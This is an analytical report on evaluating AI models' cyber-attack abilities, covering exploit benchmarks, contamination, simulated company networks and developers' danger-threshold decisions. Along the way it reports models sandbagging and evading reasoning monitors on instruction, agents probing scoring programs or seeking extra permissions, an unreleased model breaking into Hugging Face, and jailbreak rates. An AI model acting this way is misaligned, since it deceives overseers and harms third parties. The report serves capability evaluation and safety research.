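Live contests are harder for models to outgrow than fixed benchmarks, because the organisers write new puzzles and the other teams provide a human baseline. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes entering GPT-5 in three of these contests. In the most competitive one, it came 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one puzzle. No model could have memorised the puzzles, but each contest happens only once, so later models can't take the same test under the same conditions.

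Other benchmarks use real software with flaws that have since been disclosed and fixed. They differ mainly in how far an attack has to get.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 contest puzzles | Finding the hidden string | Mythos Preview: 100% of 35 |
| CVE-Bench | Flaws in web applications | The attack has its intended effect | Retired by OpenAI |
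| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws in 188 projects | The program crashes | Not among Astra's tests |
| SEC-bench Pro | 183 flaws in JavaScript engines | Triggering the intended flaw | Astra: 85.4% |
| ExploitGym | 869 flaws in programs, a browser engine and Linux | Running code on the target through the intended flaw | Astra: 42.4% |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | Up to 16 steps, ending in the attacker's code running | Astra: 100% |

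*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) shows how much a benchmark score depends on the definition of success. In its standard set-up, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 flaws but never managed to run its own code. It would have scored 66% on a benchmark that counted only triggering flaws, and zero on one that counted only running its own code. Mythos Preview triggered 37 flaws and used 18 of them to run its own code.

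Anthropic also found this difference among its own models. Claude Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at identifying flaws but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. On ExploitGym, OpenAI reports scores of 22.0% for Opus 5, 30.4% for Mythos 5.1 and 30.3% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Astra on old flaws and new ones

When Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May 2026, no publicly available model had achieved full success in the standard set-up. By September the benchmark was saturated, with OpenAI reporting 100% for Astra even at the lowest effort setting it tried. OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded completely, so 100% means that Astra succeeded at least once in five attempts on each of the 41 flaws.

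OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra's training data probably described these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives contamination, the presence of test answers in training data, as the reason for building a new version of the benchmark. The new version contains 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends.

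| Model | ExploitBench | Version with recent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits |

The 61-point drop can't all be attributed to memory, because the new version is also harder. An attack has to work on official releases of Chrome as well as on its JavaScript engine. OpenAI also says that some of the 20 flaws may not allow full success, so a score of 100% may be impossible.

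OpenAI probably also scored the two versions differently. If it had again counted the best of several attempts, and only full successes, all scores on the 20 flaws would be multiples of 5%. The scores of 39.0%, 5.5% and 11.5% equal 78, 11 and 23 out of 200, which would fit an average over ten runs per flaw. Such an average can't be higher than the share of flaws that the model exploits at least once, and is usually lower. Sol's score fell by an even larger factor than Astra's, as expected if the new version is harder for every model.

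The gap does show that Astra's perfect score does not mean it can exploit any published flaw of this kind. For newly disclosed flaws, 39% is the better guide. That is still high, and Astra did not rely on memory alone, because it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Astra also still leads Sol, though the size of the lead depends on the limits. It scored seven times as high as Sol under the original limit and 3.4 times as high when Sol had a higher limit.

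An outside test supports this. The security company Irregular runs FrontierCyber, in which models attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and Sol 34 (15%). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved none of the challenges in the top difficulty category. It solved 39% of those rated hard but only 30% of those rated medium, so the human ratings are a poor guide to which challenges are difficult for AI.

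All of OpenAI's figures describe Astra with the access it gives approved security professionals. The version that most customers get refuses to write exploits.

### Leaked answers and faulty tasks

Contamination shows when a model can supply details of a task that the tester has not provided. OpenAI checked for this by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about SWE-bench Verified tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some tasks.

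The usual remedy is to use new or private material. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, uses 19 programs written privately for the benchmark. Recent flaws also work, but only for a while, since the June–August flaws may be in the training data of the next models. Evaluators can also make memorised answers useless. ExploitBench changes certain values each time it checks an attack, so submissions that rely on fixed values earn no credit. Lee and Brumley found 429 such submissions. A model can still use general methods it has read about, but it seems fair to count that as ability, since a human expert can do the same.

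Faulty tasks are hardest to notice when they raise scores. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to catch tests that were too strict but miss those that were too lenient. The later audit of SWE-Bench Pro checked for both.

Faults in the scoring can matter as much as faults in the tasks. OpenAI found that SEC-bench Pro's public scoring program could not always identify which flaw an attack had used, so it added an AI reviewer to check. Lee and Brumley use automatic checks that give the same result each time, because an AI judge's verdicts can vary. OpenAI's fix probably makes its scores more accurate, but it also makes them harder to compare with scores from the public version.

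### Budgets, scaffolds and safeguards

A budget is too small if the model is still making progress when the budget runs out. Sol's score on the recent flaws doubled with looser limits, and Lyptus Research found a similar effect on its time horizons. To show this, OpenAI plots success on ExploitGym against the number of tokens used. If the curve is still rising where the budget ends, the final score understates what the model can do.

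Every way of limiting how long a model can work favours some models over others. When ExploitGym gave every model two hours, some took about eight times as many turns (one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool) as others, partly because some companies' services are faster. Lee and Brumley therefore allow 300 turns and set no time limit, but an average run then costs $204 for Mythos Preview and $30 for Opus 4.7. They doubt that more turns would have helped the weaker models much, since many of them got stuck well before the limit.

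Scaffolds can change which model looks better. Lee and Brumley ran their test with and without automatic reminders, which told a model, for example, to submit its work or to keep going. The figures below are the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached an intermediate stage:

| Model | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
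| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 |

Gemini is ahead of GPT-5.5 in one column and far behind in the other, partly because technical failures ended some of Gemini's runs early. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-5.5 reached the same stage on 20 flaws at a fifth of the cost, and fully exploited one.

CAIS runs all models in the same set-up, which makes the comparison fair but may disadvantage a model that works better with other tools. Developers tend to use the set-up that suits their model, so their results are closer to what a skilled user would get. Even so, OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound", because a model might do better with better tools or longer runs.

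Safeguards also lower scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with more safeguards on Fable. In the previous pair, Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. According to Digital Applied (2026), safeguards were triggered in 20.9% of Fable's runs, and the weaker Opus 4.8 finished the task. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that Fable 5 scored about ten points lower on another coding test after Anthropic added a new cyber safeguard. A forecaster who treated that drop as a loss of ability would underestimate how fast ability was growing.

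### One attempt or several

On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If each attempt had the same chance of success on every task and the attempts were independent, Sol's score within four would have been

1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ = 96%

The actual figure is much lower because Sol kept failing the same tasks. Extra attempts help only with tasks that a model can sometimes do.

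The relevant figure depends on the forecast. An attacker who can easily retry and can tell when an attack has worked needs only one success. An employer who has to check every piece of work cares more about the first attempt. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks, Astra solved nine of ten at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Evaluators can avoid confusion by publishing both figures, as OpenAI did for SRE-Bench.

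### Models that recognise a test

On one SWE-bench task, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A model can use this information to write code aimed at passing the tests instead of solving the user's problem. Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs and found 19 cases in which agents tried to inspect the scoring program or gain extra permissions. The researchers' safeguards blocked these attempts, and none earned credit.

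Test designers can also leave in a clue by accident. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, some early versions of Astra used a label in the test environment to work out how many answers were correct. OpenAI noticed this by reading the models' transcripts and retired the test partly because of it.

A model that recognises a test can also lower its score by doing badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, Astra could avoid detection by the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI has not reported Astra deliberately underperforming in its capability tests without being told to. But it found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, so a low score from such a model is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

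## Testing in simulated networks

Most hacking benchmarks test one skill at a time on a single target. To take over a company's network, an attacker has to move from one machine to the next and recover from mistakes. This can involve dozens of steps and take human experts hours, days or weeks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out the whole attack on a simulated network.

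### From puzzles to networks

AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag puzzles, then built its own ranges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and that they poorly predicted how an attacker would fare on a monitored network. The puzzles also soon became too easy. Before April 2025 no model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts.

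Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on the individual tasks in an attack but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that testing tasks separately understates the risk, but if anything, this evidence suggests that it overstates the risk, since such tests would give a high score to a model that couldn't carry out an attack.

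### How AISI scores a range

The Last Ones, AISI's most widely reported range, simulates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The designers planted a route to the data and divided it into 32 steps and nine milestones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

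AISI reports both the average number of steps a model completes and the number of runs in which it completes all 32. The number of full completions can jump while the average rises gradually. If a model had the same chance p of getting past each step, it would complete the range with probability p^32. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of its first 10 attempts, which would require p = 96.3%. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, which would require 98.4%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the completions.

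Real steps are not equally hard. With a 96.3% chance of success at every step, a model would average about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22, perhaps because it completed the early steps reliably and then got stuck at a few hard ones. AISI also cannot tell from the step count alone whether a model stopped because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

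AISI also counts the tokens each run uses, up to its limit of 100 million. An attacker's average cost per success is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs therefore uses about 3.3 runs' worth of tokens per success.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the NCSC reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, up from almost none 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model could finish the attack, and the models' activity tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

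In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI later gave the figure as 3 in 10. The table includes two open-weight models from the summer, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

| Model | Full completions | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
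| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best closed US models, July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

With only ten runs each, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to luck. They had nine successes between them, and if they were equally able, the newer one would have six or more of the nine about 18% of the time.

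Results on Cooling Tower are better evidence of a real difference. This range centres on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, while the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Both versions had the same name, so a forecaster who records only a model's name and release date could miss an improvement of this size.

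By July, The Last Ones was itself close to saturation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it on average, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model together, and CAISI (2026) published their preliminary results on 23 July. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the best two closed models. It was the first completion by an open-weight model that either institute had reported, a little over three months after Mythos Preview's.

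One success in ten is a shaky estimate, but the average number of steps also puts Kimi K3 well behind the closed models and ahead of GLM-5.2. How much its lower reliability would hinder an attacker depends on the target. If the true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

An attacker can afford this on a network that nobody watches. Where somebody does, any of the nine failures might give the attacker away.

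The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, they were not comparing Kimi K3 with the versions that ordinary customers use. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Someone without special access may get more use from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its next major range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its defences include separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection on individual machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models started without any login details and had to gain administrative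 control of the Windows systems in the research area.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that the range, unlike The Last Ones, had no planted route in. A success is therefore more impressive, but a failure is harder to interpret because there may be no way in. Without a planted route, the designers also have no planned sequence of steps to count, so the main results are successes, time and cost.

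AISI published them on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Sol had almost completed The Last Ones, so a high score on a weakly defended range evidently doesn't guarantee success on a better defended one.

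GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes despite succeeding in all 12 runs, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would get 12 out of 12 about 5% of the time. The successes also don't distinguish the two Astra models, and only time and cost show that the newer one is better. In that sense, Zero Energy was saturated the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

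AISI also found that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. This may be partly because models could follow a planted route in earlier ranges and had little need for original research. Even so, the finding weakens the view that AI can only repeat known attacks faster.

### What made the test easier

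AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect what the public versions would do. No human or AI responded to the attacks. The range had automatic defences, but AISI had to turn off some built-in Windows protections that did not work well inside the simulation. The range's software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

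The test network was also misconfigured, so the models could reach internal systems without first breaking in. They still had no login details, but AISI says they in effect started with a foothold inside the company. The test is therefore much better evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside than that they can get in from outside. Taking over a network from the inside is still a serious ability, because attackers often get their first foothold with a stolen password.

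The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services, real users or accumulated old equipment. This could have made the test easier, because the models had less to search, or harder, because they had fewer weaknesses to find. A real company with forgotten servers and careless staff might be an easier target, at least if nobody is watching for an attack.

AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". When a model succeeds every time, the test cannot show how much harder a network it could have handled. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human to steer the model might all improve the result. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

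This reasoning is sound for ability under the conditions of the test. But the models could do worse against a real company, because the absence of defenders and the set-up error both made their task easier. Someone who quotes AISI's phrase without these conditions could easily take it to mean that real attacks would go at least as well. AISI says only that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the two models, which concerns what they can do without restrictions.

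### Five months and five hours

AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run lasted 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 points out that the first time is for building a test and the second is for passing it, though some coverage compared them as if the model had done in five hours what took people five months. The relevant comparison is with how long skilled attackers would need to break into the same network.

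The five-hour figure is also the best of 12 runs, and the median run took almost three times as long. If evaluators need five months to build a range and a new model can solve it at once, they will often have no test hard enough to measure the best models. AISI cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so forecasters can't calculate a doubling time from the two ranges either.

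### The Booz Allen index

The American government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested 18 US and Chinese models for *The Offensive Frontier* (August 2026). Its Cyber Weapon Index averages two scores, each out of 100. One measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled software, and the other measures how far it gets in an attack on a company-style network, with and without stolen login details. Booz Allen checked the models' progress against the network's logs instead of relying on the models' own accounts.

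| Model | Finding flaws | Attacking a network | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok 4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 |

Given a stolen employee login, Mythos gained administrator control in every attempt. It was also the only model to succeed from outside the network without a login, which AISI has not tested in its ranges. Both US and Chinese models did well at finding a flaw that Booz Allen had hidden in a small program, but only Anthropic's best models found a real, previously unknown flaw in a large one. This difference supports AISI's decision to stop planting attack routes.

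The ranking itself is less reliable. GLM-5.2 beat Kimi K3 at attacking Booz Allen's network, while Kimi K3 got further on The Last Ones. Both results could be right, since the networks and rules differed, but a ranking that changes between ranges is not a safe basis for a general forecast. The ranking also leaves out the effect of scaffolds, which a real attacker would presumably use. Claude Sonnet 5, the only Sonnet model on the list, came 15th without a scaffold, yet Booz Allen says that Claude Sonnet with an attack scaffold rivalled Mythos.

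Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its report urges the United States to speed up AI for cyber attack and defence, a field in which the company sells services. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* notes that no one has independently checked one of the report's figures, which favours what the company sells, and that the index left out Astra. Booz Allen later reissued the report with tests of newer models, which replace parts of the August ranking.

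The August report also forecasts that within six months, by February 2027, "most models" will be able to carry out a complete attack. It doesn't say whether "most" refers to the 18 models it tested or to whatever models exist by then, and anyone scoring the forecast would have to settle that first.

### What a test of defended organisations needs

For an attack on a defended organisation to succeed, three things have to happen:

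P(success) = P(gets in) × P(reaches its goal once inside) × P(nobody stops it in time)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. Zero Energy shows that the middle probability is high for two models on one network. It provides little evidence about the first and none about the last, so the product of the probabilities could still be close to zero or close to one.

The limited evidence on the last factor suggests that models are worse at avoiding detection than at breaking into systems. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they scored almost the same at evading detection, at 52% and 51%. Irregular also found that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's findings, because AISI's hardened network had some protections switched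 off and a mistake in its set-up.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated networks, some with decoys and active protections. The best, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks that begin after the first break-in, and 46.3% when it received more detailed hints. The systems set off decoys and left warning signs, although they sometimes got past the protections on individual machines. Because the ranges are public, other researchers can repeat the tests, which they cannot easily do with AISI's. However, future models may be trained on the public ranges.

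Setting off alarms in an undefended range is weak evidence that a model can't avoid detection. The Last Ones has no penalty for triggering alarms, so the NCSC's remark about noisy models may describe how they behave when stealth doesn't matter. To find out whether models can hide, evaluators have to penalize detection, for example by letting defenders cut off a machine once they notice the intruder.

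Defenders need time to do this, and they have less of it against the newer model. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took nearly two days. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, an attack starting at 6 p.m. would finish by 9:30 the next morning, before a team working office hours had dealt with the overnight alerts. A useful test would therefore record when defenders first noticed the attack and how far it had progressed by then.

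Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports an early test against active defence. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender changed the network during the attack. The company promotes automated defence, so independent testers should repeat the experiment. The wide range is plausible, though, because the outcome depends on the defender and the network as well as the attacker.

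AISI will add active defences and test Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. Using both starting points will separate the first two probabilities in the formula. To support claims about organisations in general, AISI would also need networks with cloud services and real users' habits, and goals closer to actual harm, such as keeping access for weeks or disrupting the business. Human attackers should try the same networks, so that the results can show whether AI adds to the threat an organisation already faces.

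RAND points out that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive to build. The results also depend on the defenders' skill, so evaluators would have to repeat the tests against teams of different ability. A model that fails against experts on duty around the clock might still succeed against a town council with two IT staff.

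## Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold

Large AI developers use written frameworks with capability thresholds, rather than test scores alone, to decide whether to release a model. To apply a framework, a company judges both what the model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can therefore give a model its highest danger rating and still release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

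### What the thresholds require

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical, the top cyber level, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with no human intervention, it can find unknown software flaws and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". An exploit is a working method of using a flaw in an attack. The second is that, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

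| Wording | What a test can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "Functional" | Whether the exploit works | Very little |
| "Zero-day" | Whether the software's maintainers already knew of the flaw | Very little |
| "Without human intervention" | Whether anyone helped during the run | Whether choosing the target and supplying its source code count as help |
| "Many" | How many targets the model broke | How many are enough |
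| "Hardened" | Which protections were switched on | Which protections a target must have |
| "Novel" | Whether the method appears in published work | How different it has to be |

Other developers' policies differ from OpenAI's. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model crossed the cyber threshold if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to raise expected harm on a severe scale. No test measures that increase directly, because it depends on who would use the model and against whom. A model that made thousands of mediocre criminals more productive, but needed their help at every step, might have crossed this threshold without reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate.

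### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also reports that the company then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI took these precautions because it could not show that the model was safe, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous.

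OpenAI had a recent reason for caution, because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation that summer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said nobody was monitoring that model because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

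OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. As Constantin reports, OpenAI had paused some training for about two weeks and introduced monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes and uses roughly 20% more computing power. The company also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. The verdict two weeks later used the same two conditions as the August notice, so OpenAI did not move its thresholds to suit the result, as a company could if it rewrote them while judging a model.

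OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, citing benchmarks and assessments led by its own experts. The benchmarks alone could not have established this. For example, Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench came from flaws that were already public, whereas the exploit condition requires unknown ones.

The expert-led assessments fit the condition much better. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating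 system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control in less than 12 hours.

These results are strong evidence on the parts of the threshold that can be tested. The exploits worked, the flaws were new, and nobody supplied the ideas. Asking Astra to try the official version corrected the test, though a strict reader could call it intervention. The evidence for "many" is weaker. OpenAI describes two targets from these assessments. In an internal test of software modelled on OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

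OpenAI's public summary is also looser than its threshold. According to the summary, Astra can attack "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person's guidance at one step in ten would fit that description but would not meet the exploit condition.

OpenAI publishes numerical guides for biology. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, its guide is 31%, about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI gives no such number for the Critical cyber threshold and doesn't say how long human experts would have needed for the browser or the operating system. Outsiders can see why OpenAI reached its verdict, but without these figures they can't tell how far above the threshold Astra is or how close a slightly weaker model might come to it.

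### The terms of release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the verdict. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Those safeguards had to address both the danger that someone would use Astra for an attack and the danger that Astra would take a harmful action nobody had asked for.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI restricts the dangerous ability to people it has vetted. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit, while the version available through Daybreak Blue, the access programme for approved defenders, completed 92%. OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and widen access later. Daybreak Blue still has limits, and Astra completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests under the programme.

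The restriction works only if users can't talk the standard version out of refusing, which is known as jailbreaking. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same chance and attempts were independent, someone who tried eight times would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915⁸ = 51%

Real attempts are not independent, and this test covers only the model's own refusals. Customers also face filters that can block an answer, and OpenAI can ban their accounts. Four outside companies tested Astra together with its filters and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

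To check for unauthorised actions, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added to the system card that seeing no failures does not prove a model is reliable. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions while customers use it, but acknowledges that the monitor can miss harmful behaviour or react too late.

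OpenAI gave a fuller account of its precautions on 18 November, with separate rules for research, internal use and release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Training takes place without an internet connection, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Somebody has to notice a problem first, so the delay before an alert matters as much as the 35 seconds.

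### Was the target hardened?

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and reached a more mixed conclusion than OpenAI did. Irregular judged that attackers using Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Three months later, AISI reported that Astra and its successor had taken over the Zero Energy network, and said the results supported the Critical rating.

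| Evaluator | Target | Protections | Outcome for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A browser and an operating system | Official browser release; hardened configuration of the operating system | Broke both |
| Irregular | 226 challenges on real software and hardware | Varied | Solved 86, none on fully hardened targets |
| AISI | A simulated company network | Automatic defences, with some Windows protections off and nobody responding | Succeeded in all completed runs |

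OpenAI and Irregular both tested whether Astra could break into a browser, and their results differed. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a layer that confines an attack to one part of the program, so it did not count Astra's success as a complete break-in. In OpenAI's assessment, Astra got past the sandbox too. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI allowed many helper agents, web access and 41 hours in total, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. The browsers may also have differed, but neither organisation has named the one it used.

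Irregular's hardest category had only seven challenges, and Astra solved none of them. If Astra had a 35% chance of solving each one, it would still fail all seven about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ = 4.9%). The result therefore rules out little beyond near-certain success against such targets.

Whether the three assessments agree depends on what "hardened" means. If it means running current software with the maker's normal protections, OpenAI's two main results involved hardened targets. Irregular's finding is compatible with those results if "fully hardened" is a stricter standard, as the word "fully" suggests. If "hardened" requires the best protection now available, Irregular's finding counts against the rating. If it requires monitoring by people who can respond to an attack, none of the three assessments tested a hardened target.

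The first meaning seems closest to OpenAI's threshold, which mentions hardened systems, not perfectly defended ones. On that reading, all three assessments agree, and the remaining doubt is about "many". AISI's result adds evidence on the attack condition. Zorz reports that Astra received only an objective and worked out its own route through the network. But AISI's result came three months after the release, so it can support the decision only in hindsight.

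### How Anthropic handled Mythos

When Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, outside testers were similarly unsure whether it could attack well-defended systems. Even after the model completed The Last Ones, AISI said it "cannot say for sure," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Anthropic limited access to the model to selected users.

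Limiting Mythos Preview to a chosen group prevents people outside it from jailbreaking the model. OpenAI's approach lacks this protection, since anyone who finds a serious jailbreak in the public version of Astra may gain access to abilities meant for vetted defenders. But Anthropic's restriction also keeps everyone else from using the model, even for work unrelated to hacking, and leaves defenders outside the group with weaker tools. Anthropic's later pairs of models, with more safeguards on Fable than on Mythos, are closer to OpenAI's arrangement.

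Anthropic became more cautious again in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. OpenAI had decided in September that its safeguards were good enough for Astra. Both companies may have been right about their own products, since their models and filters differ. The pause shows how much a release can depend on the second judgement, about safeguards, even when nobody disputes that the models are capable.

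### What experts add to a benchmark

The experts' discovery about the browser shows what a red-team evaluation adds. A program that only checked whether the attack worked would have recorded a success after 29 hours, and the score would have overstated what Astra did. Experts can also set problems to which nobody knows the answer, so the model cannot have memorised the solution and may produce results that the test's designers did not expect. And they can look for ways around a safeguard, changing their approach each time an attempt fails.

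The same freedom makes the results harder to use in a forecast. A red-team evaluation often covers only a few targets, takes days, and is hard to repeat the same way on the next model. Astra's 41 hours on one browser can't go on the same trend line as another model's score on 200 fixed tasks.

A success is also much more informative than a failure. Breaking into a browser shows that Astra has the ability to do so, at least under those conditions. If Astra fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have refused the task, or the testers may have used the wrong tools or stopped too early. The Next Web reports that Booz Allen saw a model decline a task because it had no login details, while a version of the same model tuned for cyber work carried out the task.

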